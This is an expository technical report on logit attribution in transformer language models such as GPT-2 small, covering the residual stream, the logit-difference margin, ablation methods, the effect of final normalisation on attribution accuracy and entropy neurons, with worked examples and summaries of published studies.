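# Logit attribution and circuit-level reconstruction: how completely a few components can account for a language model's output

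## How a transformer produces its logits

A language model such as GPT-2 takes a piece of text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each add their output to a running total, and the logits are computed from the final total. A researcher can therefore split a logit into contributions from each part of the network. This is called logit attribution, and it is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a network's trained weights carry out.

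The idea goes back to 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, decoded GPT-2's running total at intermediate layers as if it were the final one. This technique, now known as the logit lens, showed sensible guesses at the next word well before the last layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote out small transformers as explicit sums of paths from input to output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small, to 26 of its attention heads.

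GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but it remains a common test case because there is so much earlier work to compare against. Its dimensions serve as the example here.

### From a token to the residual stream

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model makes a prediction at every token position, but the one of interest is at the final "to".

GPT-2 small first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the token "to", called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Twelve blocks follow, each with an attention layer of twelve heads and then a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Every layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream,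 which does no processing of its own.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues break the work of one head into three steps. First, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix to get a "value" vector. Second, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors from the current position and the earlier ones. It computes the weights, called the attention pattern, by comparing the content of the current position with the content of each of those positions. Third, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The output of an attention layer is therefore the sum of the outputs of its heads. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix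 into one block per head gives exactly the same answer.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes a single number, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The layer's output is also a sum over its neurons.

At the end of the last block, then, the residual stream at "to" is

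$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h} + b_\ell + m_\ell\Big),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding with its position vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of block $\ell$ wrote, $b_\ell$ is a fixed bias vector belonging to the attention layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. There is no approximation in this.

The terms are not independent, though. A head in block 9 computes its attention pattern from a stream that already contains the outputs of blocks 1 to 8. Most of the difficulties with logit attribution arise because components add their outputs to the stream, but attention patterns and neurons respond non-linearly to its contents.

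### From the residual stream to probabilities

The model normalises the final vector before computing the logits. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The division complicates attribution because the divisor depends on every term in the sum that forms the vector.

The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into logits. It holds one vector of 768 numbers, a readout direction, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and the logit of a token is the dot product of its readout direction with the normalised stream:

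$$z_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{final}}).$$

The last step is the softmax, which makes every score positive by exponentiating it and then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, prints the scores for a nearly identical prompt, in which the opening clause names John before Mary and John gives a bottle of milk. These are the five highest-scoring tokens. The middle column shows each token's logit minus 15.35, the logit of "John".

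| Next token | Logit | Logit minus 15.35 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 2.74 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 0.03 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 0.00 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | −0.10 | 4.11% |
| his | 14.84 | −0.51 | 2.73% |

Either column of logits gives the same probabilities, provided the subtraction covers the entire vocabulary. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator of the softmax and every term of the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on tool use by language-model agents, includes a short proof of the converse, that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by a constant.

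A logit of 18.09 is meaningful only relative to the other logits. A component that raised all 50,257 logits by 5 would seem important if judged only by the logit of "Mary", but it would have no effect on the model's prediction. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a preprint on instability in model reasoning, addresses this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary before making comparisons. Circuit research more commonly uses the difference between two logits.

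### The margin, and the indirect-object task

The margin, or logit difference, is the logit of the answer minus the logit of a rival, either one that the researcher names or whichever other token scores highest. Any constant added to both drops out. The margin also has a direct reading in terms of probability, since

$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}.$$

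In the table the margin is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues studied this pair of names and others like it in a task they call indirect object identification. The opening clause introduces two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the right continuation is the other one, the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other tokens, such as "the" and "them", are also good continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a preprint that uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of just 79.7%, perhaps also because the model can score "Mary"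 above "John" and still rank a third token first.

The margin does not depend on the logits of third tokens, which is mostly an advantage. Much of the network's computation on the prompt establishes that a person should come next, and this raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite parts of a network's internal state, prefer the margin because it isolates the choice between the names from the question of whether the next token is a name. They also prefer it because components contribute to it additively. Apart from the normalisation, the margin is the projection of the residual stream onto one fixed direction, $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$, so a component that writes a given amount along this direction shifts the margin by the same amount whatever the other components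 did. The effect on a token's probability, by contrast, depends on its starting value. By their estimate, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends the margin, and notes that measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

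The margin can grow because the right name's logit rose or because the wrong name's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that crude damage to the network can lower the wrong name's logit and look like an improvement, so they advise checking the individual logits too.

The margin on a single prompt can also be misleading. The TransformerLens notebook runs eight prompts in four pairs, and the two prompts in each pair differ only in who does the giving. The average margin is 3.55, but in the pair about Dan and Sid it is 1.72 when "Dan" is the right answer and 5.28 when "Sid" is. Some of that gap must reflect a preference for one name, or for one place in the sentence, regardless of who does the giving. Averaging over both versions cancels this preference.

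### Components, circuits and ablation

A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher counts separately, at whatever scale the researcher chooses. In GPT-2 small, the components could be the 24 attention and feed-forward layers, the 144 attention heads, or the nearly 37,000 neurons. They could also be finer, such as single channels of an attention head or features that a separately trained network has learned to pick out of the activations. Each choice groups the terms of the residual stream's sum differently but leaves the total unchanged.

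A circuit is a subset of components that someone proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Wang and colleagues include the connections and define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's whole computation; Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature means simply a collection of components, with no claim that it is the smallest one that would do. The indirect-object circuit has three main groups of heads, which correspond to a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting what remains:

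- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and register that this name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They fetch the information about the repeated name and steer the next group's attention away from it.
- Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it into the residual stream in a form that raises its logit.

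Several smaller groups make up the rest of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues looked only for attention heads and left the feed-forward layers, normalisation and embeddings running as normal, so the list is short partly because it excludes those other components.

Ablation is the standard way to test whether a component matters. We replace the component's output with a reference value and measure how the margin changes. The result depends heavily on the reference value, and three are in common use.

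Zero ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues observed that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head always writes roughly the same vector, later layers may rely on that vector being there, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information the head carried. They also found the results noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a preprint from May 2026, still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but it acknowledges the same objection and repeats the experiments with averages as a check.

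Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form as their test sentences but with three unrelated names. One name occurs twice in every test sentence, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

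Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on one other input. If that input is the same sentence with Mary as the giver, both names stay where they were and only the repeated name changes. A component that produces the same output for both versions will seem irrelevant, even if the model could not do the task without it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example from factual recall, swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that establish that the answer should be a country.

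Variants exist. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that hurts the model least.

The logit lens has a version of the zero problem, because decoding the stream after block 6 amounts to setting everything the later blocks write to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method works reasonably well on GPT-2 but breaks down on several other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, so a partial sum does not necessarily decode to a rough version of the final prediction. Their fix included replacing the zero with a learned constant and translating each layer's representation into the form that the unembedding takes as input.

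### What the uncounted components do

Researchers have several ways to measure how much of a model's output a few components account for. They can measure every component's contribution in the intact model and add up the largest few. They can ablate everything outside a circuit, run what is left, and report the share of the behaviour that survives, called faithfulness. Or they can replace parts of the network with learned features and see how well the substitute reproduces the original. These are different experiments, so a circuit can score well on one and badly on another.

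The duplicate-token heads, for example, write information about the repeated name into the residual stream at the second "John", but the logits of interest are computed from the stream at "to". What these heads write at the second "John" therefore doesn't appear in a list of direct contributions to the margin between "Mary" and "John". The name-mover heads do appear in the list, but they would have much less basis for attending to "Mary" without the signal that starts at the second "John".

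## Direct logit attribution as a sum of component contributions

Direct logit attribution calculates each component's direct contribution to a token's logit by projecting the component's output onto that token's readout direction. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, during which the researcher records what each component added to the residual stream and the number by which the final normalisation divided the total.

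### Deriving the formula

The final residual stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers, along with the attention biases. Call each of these terms $c$, so that $x_{\text{final}} = \sum_c c$. GPT-2's final normalisation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ is the learned scale (usually called the gain), $\beta$ is the learned shift, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

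Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so centring each component's output separately and then adding gives the same vector as adding first and centring afterwards. Multiplying by the gain is linear too. The divisor $\sigma$ depends on all the components at once, but once the run is over it is just a number, and dividing a sum by a number is the same as dividing every term by it. Taking the dot product with the readout direction $w_v$ of token $v$ then gives

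$$z_v = \sum_c \frac{w_v \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (c - \bar{c}\,\mathbf{1})\big)}{\sigma} + w_v \cdot \beta + b_v,$$

where $b_v$ is a bias that some models add to each logit. Each term under the summation sign is the direct contribution of one component. For this run the equation is exact, though the frozen $\sigma$ becomes a source of error as soon as someone uses the terms to predict what would happen without a component.

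Interpretability software often applies the gain and centring to the readout direction in advance. If $r_v$ is $\gamma \odot w_v$ with the mean of its entries subtracted from each entry, then the contribution of $c$ is $r_v \cdot c / \sigma$, which gives the same result.

Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a simpler normalisation that divides by the root mean square of the entries, with no centring and no shift. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a preprint on how models label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples, write the sum for this case. With $\rho$ for the root mean square and $w = \gamma \odot (w_y - w_{y'})$ for the direction that separates the labels $y$ and $y'$, the margin is

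$$z_y - z_{y'} = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_\ell w \cdot m_\ell}{\rho},$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ are the head outputs and $m_\ell$ are the feed-forward outputs.

Biases need care because they enter at different points. The output bias of an attention or feed-forward layer belongs to the layer as a whole, not to any of its heads or neurons. Both output biases are part of the residual stream, so the model divides them by $\sigma$ along with everything else. Heads can also have a bias on their value vectors. The attention weights at a position sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) divides that vector among the attended positions in proportion to the attention weights.

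The terms $w_v \cdot \beta$ and $b_v$ are added after the division. They are the same for every prompt and belong to no component. In a margin, they add a constant that favors one token over the other. A researcher who leaves them out will get a total that differs from the model's margin by that constant on every prompt.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, the model has two heads and one feed-forward layer, and the final normalisation divides by the root mean square with a gain of 1. The components write

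- embedding: $(0, 1)$
- head A: $(3, 0)$
- head B: $(2, 1)$
- feed-forward layer: $(-1, 2)$

The total is $(4, 4)$, and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(16+16)/2} = 4$. Let the direction for the margin be $(2, -1)$. Head A's contribution is $(2 \times 3 - 1 \times 0)/4 = 1.5$. In the same way, the embedding contributes $-0.25$, head B contributes $0.75$ and the feed-forward layer contributes $-1.0$. These add up to $1.0$, which matches the margin the model computes from the total, $(2 \times 4 - 1 \times 4)/4 = 1.0$.

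Head A alone "explains" 150% of the margin because some of the other contributions are negative. The two heads together add 2.25 to the margin, and the embedding and the feed-forward layer subtract 1.25. Counting head B as well as head A makes the overshoot worse, so a percentage of a signed total is a poor measure of how much of the mechanism someone has found.

The percentage also depends on what the total includes. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a preprint that counts the components behind single predictions, excludes the token and position embeddings and measures each share against the total contribution of the rest of the network. In the example, that total would be 1.25, and head A's share would drop to 120% even though the model's behavior is the same.

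### Choosing the target

The same recorded outputs give different rankings of components depending on which number the researcher decomposes. This number is usually the answer's raw logit, that logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, or that logit minus the logit of a rival token.

We can compare them in the example by giving the model a vocabulary of three tokens. The answer has readout direction $(3, 1)$, the rival has $(1, 2)$, and the third token has $(5, -3)$. The first two still differ by $(2, -1)$, as before. The logits are 4, 3 and 2, with an average of 3.

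| Component | Answer's raw logit | Answer minus vocabulary average | Answer minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Head A | 2.25 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Head B | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward layer | −0.25 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns have the same total but nearly opposite rankings. Head A contributes the most to the margin but nothing relative to the vocabulary average, because it raises the third token's logit more than the answer's. The feed-forward layer lowers the third token's logit by 2.75 and raises the rival's by 0.75, which helps the answer relative to the average token but hurts it relative to the rival, the only token that came close.

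If a component adds the same amount to every token's logit, the raw logit changes but the other two targets do not. Such a shift cancels in any combination of logits whose weights sum to zero. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a preprint that breaks contributions down into learned features, notes this for the margin.

Subtracting the vocabulary average from the answer's logit is the same as averaging the answer's margins over every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 this gives equal weight to all 50,257 tokens, nearly all of which are implausible next tokens. A component that lowers the logits of thousands of such tokens will rank highly even if it does nothing to separate "Mary" from "John". Subtracting the average is reasonable for explaining why a word came up at all, but the margin is better for explaining why the model chose it over a particular alternative.

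Ferrando and colleagues use the margin for this reason. Given "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small assigns 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have", a difference of 3.1 in logits. Their attribution of this difference correctly identifies "report", the noun the verb must agree with, rather than the nearer plural "Impressionists".

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, splits the forbidden word's raw logit into one term per attention layer and one per feed-forward layer. The feed-forward terms are positive in every late layer, whether or not the model obeys. This doesn't show that these layers promote the forbidden word in particular, since they might raise the logits of many other tokens just as much. The difference in contributions between failures and successes is more informative, and the paper finds that the feed-forward layers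 account for more of that difference than the attention layers do.

Oskin ranks components by their contribution to the logit minus the vocabulary average, but when he removes components and reruns the model, he measures the damage by the margin over the strongest competitor. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits move. The margin cancels the part of this change that is equal across logits, though the smaller divisor still enlarges the margin. In a model Oskin trained himself with GPT-2's architecture, the raw logit and the margin gave conflicting results about whether a removal had hurt the answer in 3% of cases at the median number of removed components. Among models trained by others, the figure reached 45%.

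### Levels of detail

A researcher can split each contribution further. Each split breaks a vector into smaller vectors that add up to it, and the projection is linear, so the pieces always add up to the contribution they came from. These are the numbers of terms for GPT-2 small at the last of the 14 tokens in the prompt about Mary and John, leaving out the embedding and biases:

| Split | Number of terms |
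|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Attention heads, by source position | 2,016 |
| Attention channels | 9,216 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 36,864 |

Heads, source positions and channels are three ways to divide up the 12 attention layers, while neurons divide up the 12 feed-forward layers. A full account uses one row for each kind of layer. For example, the channels and neurons together make 46,080 terms.

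Splitting a head by source position uses the fact that its output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the contribution to the logit of $v$ is

$$\frac{r_v \cdot a_{\ell,h}}{\sigma} = \sum_{j} \alpha_{j}\, \frac{r_v \cdot (W_O\, v_{j})}{\sigma},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector there, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. In the example, head B's output of $(2, 1)$ could come from $(3, -1)$ at one position and $(-1, 2)$ at another. Their contributions to the margin are $1.75$ and $-1.0$, which sum to the head's $0.75$.

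A position contributes to a head's logit attribution only if the head attends to it and the vector fetched from there points along the readout direction. Attention weights measure only the first condition. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that scoring heads by attention is equivalent to scoring them by contribution only if we assume that a head would write the same thing from every position. That assumption fails badly in some cases. Gao and Gao describe heads that, when no label has yet repeated, place most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing in particular from it.

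Position-level terms can also be used to compare whole stretches of a prompt. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a developer's instruction to answer in English and a user's demand for French. For each head, they separately sum the contributions from the developer's words and the user's words, then look for heads where the user's sum is larger. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation. Omitting the scale doesn't affect which sum is larger, since both would be divided by the same number, but omitting the gain could, because the gain weights the entries of the vector unequally.

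By the later layers, the residual stream at "store" also contains information that earlier heads brought from other words, so that source position does not represent only the word "store". Ferrando and colleagues estimate this mixing and use it to attribute contributions to the original tokens, which extends the analysis beyond the component that wrote last.

The other way to divide a head's output is by channel. A head in GPT-2 small averages value vectors of 64 numbers, and each number in the average multiplies its own fixed vector in the output matrix. An attention channel therefore has the same form as a feed-forward neuron, a single number times a fixed vector, so Oskin counts the two together. Channels and source positions divide the same output in different directions, like the columns and rows of a table.

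Splitting contributions more finely preserves their total but can change which components look important, and how many. A layer with a contribution near zero may contain neurons with large contributions of opposite sign. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, ordinary attribution assigns the final layer +0.7 logits. When this is split into learned features, those for verifying and checking contribute +3.5. Features for "assume" and related verbs, along with others, cancel most of this. Someone who listed components by layer would probably have overlooked the final layer.

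### An exact sum as a check on the bookkeeping

If the researcher has recorded everything correctly, the contributions add up to the model's logit. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a preprint on conflicting facts within a model's memory, reports a discrepancy of at most 0.0001. Gao and Gao report average errors of 0.045 and 0.048 on the margin in two models. They ran the models in a 16-bit format that rounds numbers between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125, so rounding may well account for most of the error. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the same sum to reward models, which score whole responses during training, using the weights that produce the score as the readout direction.

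Checking that the component contributions sum to the model's actual logit is useful for finding bugs. The sum will be wrong if a bias is missing, a normalization scale is taken from the wrong position, or a layer's output is recorded before all of its processing is complete.

The component contributions sum to the model's logit by construction, so the match cannot support a claim about how the model works. The model computed its logit from the sum of these vectors, and the researcher has added the same vectors again in a different order. An untrained transformer with random weights would pass the same check, and so would an arbitrary grouping of components, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered heads.

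The check also fails to detect some mistakes. If faulty code recorded head A's output in the example as $(1, 1)$ and head B's as $(4, 0)$, the total would still be $(4, 4)$ and the margin 1.0, but head A's contribution would fall from 1.5 to 0.25 and head B's would rise from 0.75 to 2.0.

Even when every entry is right, the sum credits only the component that wrote to the stream, whatever prompted it to write. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, a short note that also leaves out the normalisation, makes the gap explicit by writing the logits as

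$$W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a),$$

where $a$ is a head's output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ stands for everything that the model computes afterwards. Attribution gives the head credit for the first term only. Whatever later layers do in response to $a$ is in the second term and goes to their account.

Gao and Gao's results on the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B illustrate how much this can matter. On prompts with twelve labelled examples, the margin averages 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributes 0.66, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late feed-forward layers −0.11. Earlier heads have a larger effect than these direct contributions show. When Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty earlier heads with those from a prompt whose answer was the other label, the margin moved by about 60% of the full change. These heads collect label information, much of which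 reaches the logits only through the outputs of later layers. Gao and Gao call their decomposition an identity and say that it does not test whether their proposed circuit is faithful.

Two studies tested their attributions with predictions that could have turned out wrong. Ferrando and colleagues took sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should settle the choice of next word, and checked whether that earlier word ranked near the top of their attributions. It ranked there more consistently than with methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Zeng and colleagues used their attributions to pick attention heads, then amplified those heads' value vectors for the developer's words and weakened those for the user's. On one benchmark of conflicting instructions, this edit raised the rate at which models followed the developer from less than 18% to as much as 92%.

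In other studies, direct contribution has been a worse guide to causal importance. Nadaf ranked the layers of two reward models by contribution and again by how much the score changed when he swapped a layer's output between a better and a worse response. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Gao and Gao took the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers and predicted from those contributions that disabling the heads would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with an uncertainty interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24, and they count the result as weak support.

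## What the final normalisation does to the sum

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number called the scale. Direct logit attribution fixes the scale at its value in the recorded run, so the sum is exact only for that run. Removing a component would change the scale, and therefore the contributions of all the remaining components.

### Direct effect

To measure a component's direct effect, the researcher subtracts its output $c$ from the final residual stream $x$, normalises again, and takes the difference in the logit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, treat attribution as an approximation to this quantity. With $\sigma(x)$ for the scale, the two are

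$$\mathrm{DE}_v(c) = w_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) - w_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x - c), \qquad \mathrm{DLA}_v(c) = \frac{r_v \cdot c}{\sigma(x)}.$$

The direct effect still leaves later components as they were, whereas in a real removal they would recompute their outputs too.

We can write the gap between the two explicitly. Let $z$ be the logit without its fixed biases, and let $s = \sigma(x)/\sigma(x-c)$ be the factor by which the other contributions grow once $c$ is gone. The other components contributed $z - \mathrm{DLA}(c)$ in total and now contribute $s$ times that, so

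$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c) - (s-1)\,\big(z - \mathrm{DLA}(c)\big).$$

In a two-dimensional example, one component writes $a = (3, 1)$, another writes $b = (1, 3)$, and the logit is read along $(1, 0)$ after root-mean-square normalisation. With both components, the stream is $(4, 4)$, its root mean square is 4, and the logit is $4/4 = 1$. Without $a$, the stream is $(1, 3)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the logit is $1/2.24 = 0.45$. Without $b$, the stream is $(3, 1)$, its root mean square is again $2.24$, and the logit is $3/2.24 = 1.34$.

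| Component | Attribution | Logit without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| b | 0.25 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.21 |

Attribution assigns $b$ a quarter of the logit, but removing $b$ would raise the logit, because the numerator would shrink by 25% and the divisor by 44%. Most of what $b$ wrote is in the second entry, which affects the divisor but not the numerator. Both results are correct, but attribution measures $b$'s share of the logit the model produced, while removal compares that logit with one from a stream the model never produced.

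The direct effects also don't add up to the logit, and dividing the components more finely makes this worse. If 100 identical neurons each wrote a hundredth of $a$, and another 100 each wrote a hundredth of $b$, the direct effects would total about 0.25 for the first group and −0.25 for the second. They sum to nearly zero because normalisation discards the length of the stream. The model computes the same logit from $(4, 4)$ as from $(3.96, 3.96)$, so removing the same small fraction of every component has no effect, and the individual effects must nearly cancel. Attribution keeps its exact total at any level of detail only because it holds the scale fixed.

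The same formula holds with the margin in place of $z$, but the correction is usually smaller. On the prompt about Mary and John, a scale 1% smaller would raise the "Mary" logit of 18.09 by about 0.18, but the margin of 2.74 by only 0.03.

### How large the gap is in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between attribution and direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and computed both quantities for each head, using the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average size of the difference by the average size of the direct effect. The resulting error was 49% (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), compared with 88% in the example above.

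That is a large error for a method that people often use as a first look at which heads matter. But it is an average over all the heads, and circuit studies usually focus on a few with unusually large contributions. It is also the error on a raw logit, and the error on a margin may well be smaller, for the reason just given. The result does rule out a simple correction factor, because Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the size of the error and the size of the effect.

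An earlier comparison had much more favourable results. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and studied how it favours end years after 32. They took the neurons in the second-to-last feed-forward layer that mattered most for the task and projected each one's output onto the readout directions of the two-digit years. They then checked the results by path patching, which replaces a component's output along a single route. They patched the route from each neuron straight to the logits, using the neuron's output on the same sentence with 01 as the start year. The model recomputed the normalisation on the altered stream, and the change in logits measures the neuron's direct effect relative to its output on the 01 sentence rather than to zero.

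For the top three neurons, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern of favoured and disfavoured years but differed in magnitude. The same was true of the sum over the top ten, and patching all ten at once showed the same pattern as adding up their separate effects. Hanna and colleagues concluded that worries about the simpler method "are not dire".

The two studies are compatible. Hanna and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye and did not calculate an error. Their projection left out the normalisation, so a difference in magnitude was to be expected. They also picked neurons with a strong effect on the years, which are the least likely to act mainly through the scale. They replaced outputs instead of deleting them, so anything a neuron wrote on both prompts stayed in the residual stream and kept contributing to the scale. Baroni and colleagues deleted the entire output of every head,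 including heads that had nothing to do with the token in question. The greater-than result is good evidence that attribution can recover which tokens an important neuron promotes, but weaker evidence about the size of the neuron's effect on the logits.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

If the scale were the same on every run, $s$ would always be 1 and attribution would equal the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They kept the centring, gain and shift, but replaced each vector's standard deviation with a fixed average.

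Making this change everywhere at once irreparably damages the model, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and continued training in between. In GPT-2 small they began with the feed-forward layers, moved on to the inputs of the attention heads, and replaced the final normalisation last, at step 104 of 300. An extra term in the training objective pushed the final stream toward a similar standard deviation at every position. The procedure took 1.5 hours on one GPU.

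In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the error between attribution and direct effect was necessarily 0%, because the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. A control model that kept its normalisation through the same amount of extra training is more informative. Its error was 58%, so the extra training alone did not reduce the error.

Performance fell modestly. Baroni and colleagues report that the cross-entropy loss of GPT-2 small (the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token) rose from 2.790 to 2.876 on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore fell by about 8%. The control model's loss was 2.811, and training for longer did not close the gap.

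For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the loss on the filtered data rose by only 0.025. On the unfiltered Pile, however, its average loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original. Three documents out of 10,000 caused this increase, and the median loss hardly changed. The three documents contained control characters and similar tokens that were missing from the data used for the extra training, and after one of these tokens appeared, the model became extremely confident in wrong predictions.

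The models without normalisation also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream vector at the first token normally grows to nearly ten times the length of the vectors at other tokens. Without normalisation, it stays about the same length as the others, and fewer heads attend strongly to that token. Attribution is therefore exact for a model closely related to GPT-2, not for GPT-2 itself, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals.

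Removing normalisation did not make every linear approximation more accurate. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a researcher replaced an internal activation with its value on another prompt. On 480 indirect-object prompts, these estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the transformer's other non-linear operations cause the errors. Those operations lie between an early activation and the logits, but not between the final stream and the logits.

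### Entropy neurons

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group in the last feed-forward layer that earlier work had named entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, but the vectors project almost equally onto the readout directions of different tokens, so they barely favour one token over another. Training normally penalises large weights, so the vectors' length suggested that the neurons were useful in some other way.

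Because of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix, about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their output increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens stays much the same.

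For a neuron with an attribution of exactly zero, the formula for the direct effect reduces to $-(s-1)z$. Suppose such a neuron makes the scale 10% larger on the prompt about Mary and John. Without it, the margin would be about 3.01 instead of 2.74, and "Mary" would be about 20 times as probable as "John" instead of 15. In the attribution, this effect appears only as slightly smaller contributions from every other component. Changing the ranking measure doesn't reveal it, because the neuron's entry is zero for the raw logit, the logit minus the vocabulary average and the margin.

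Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen at its original value. They call the frozen version the "direct effect", which is close to what attribution captures. Their "total effect", which recomputes the scale, corresponds to the direct effect as defined in this report. The two measurements barely differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where changes in the scale accounted for about 80% of the effect. That share was similar in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where the neurons must also act on the logits more directly.

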